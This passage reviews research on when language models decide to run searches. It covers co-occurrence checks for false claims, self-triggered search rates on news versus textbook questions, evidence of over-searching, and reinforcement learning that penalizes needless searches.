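A local index of the training text needs about 28 terabytes of disk space but no graphics processors, and each lookup takes milliseconds. Counts can't help with events that happened after the text was collected. They can also trigger needless searches when a name has several forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

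A more serious weakness is that two names can occur together for many reasons. If the model says that a film's producer directed it, the producer and the film probably appear together often, so the false claim passes the check. Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each dataset and found that the check missed 48% to 53% of the false sentences. In 59% to 68% of the misses, the names occurred together but the stated relation was wrong.

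Requiring the subject, relation and object to appear as one phrase raised the detection rate from about 50% to 77–81%. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but the system needed 39% to 51% more searches. Many true claims never appear in exactly that wording, so a stricter check will also flag more true claims.

### Models that call search themselves

Many current assistants and agents have no external trigger for searches. The model can write a search request at any point, and the software runs it and returns the results. Whether the model searches depends on its training and instructions, so it may search unnecessarily or fail to search when it can't answer correctly on its own.

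*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this with 200 textbook questions and 200 questions about news published after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the textbook ones. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it responded that it lacked the information to answer, which suggests it had detected the gap.

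The wording of the questions explains part of GPT-5 mini's and Grok's success. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only one textbook question did. Each model's score was the share of news questions where it searched and answered correctly, minus the share where it failed to act on its lack of knowledge. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with time cues and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without, so they still searched for many questions that had no obvious cue.

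The test also leaves out old but obscure facts, which are the case confidence triggers were designed for. All the models got at least 98% of the textbook questions right without searching, so a model that searched only for recent events would have done very well. Also, unlike the other models, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, because of an error in the test software.

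*CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on civic information, such as local rules and services, and found that their search rates varied widely. Most skipped searches selectively. Accuracy was on average 10.0 points higher when models could search for themselves than when they answered from memory, and 9.1 points higher than with a single fixed search.

Other evidence suggests that models search too much. In a study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make up to 19 searches per question. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy levelled off after about seven, but the model became steadily worse at declining unanswerable questions as it searched more. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the tokens used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

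Web search doesn't always improve a model's answers. When Min and colleagues turned on GPT-5-chat's built-in web search for HotpotQA, exact matches fell from 37.7% to 19.8%. They suspect that the web results were noisy and that the model's search ability isn't suited to complex questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact matches fell slightly, but a looser word-overlap score rose from 67.0 to 69.8.

An agent's stated confidence may not show when it should stop searching. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, four models did tasks of up to 50 steps, and their stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks.

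Training can target the search decision directly. *SAAS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that penalizes a search only if the model could have answered from memory or had already found enough evidence. The model's abilities change during training, so the system keeps checking which questions the model can answer without searching.
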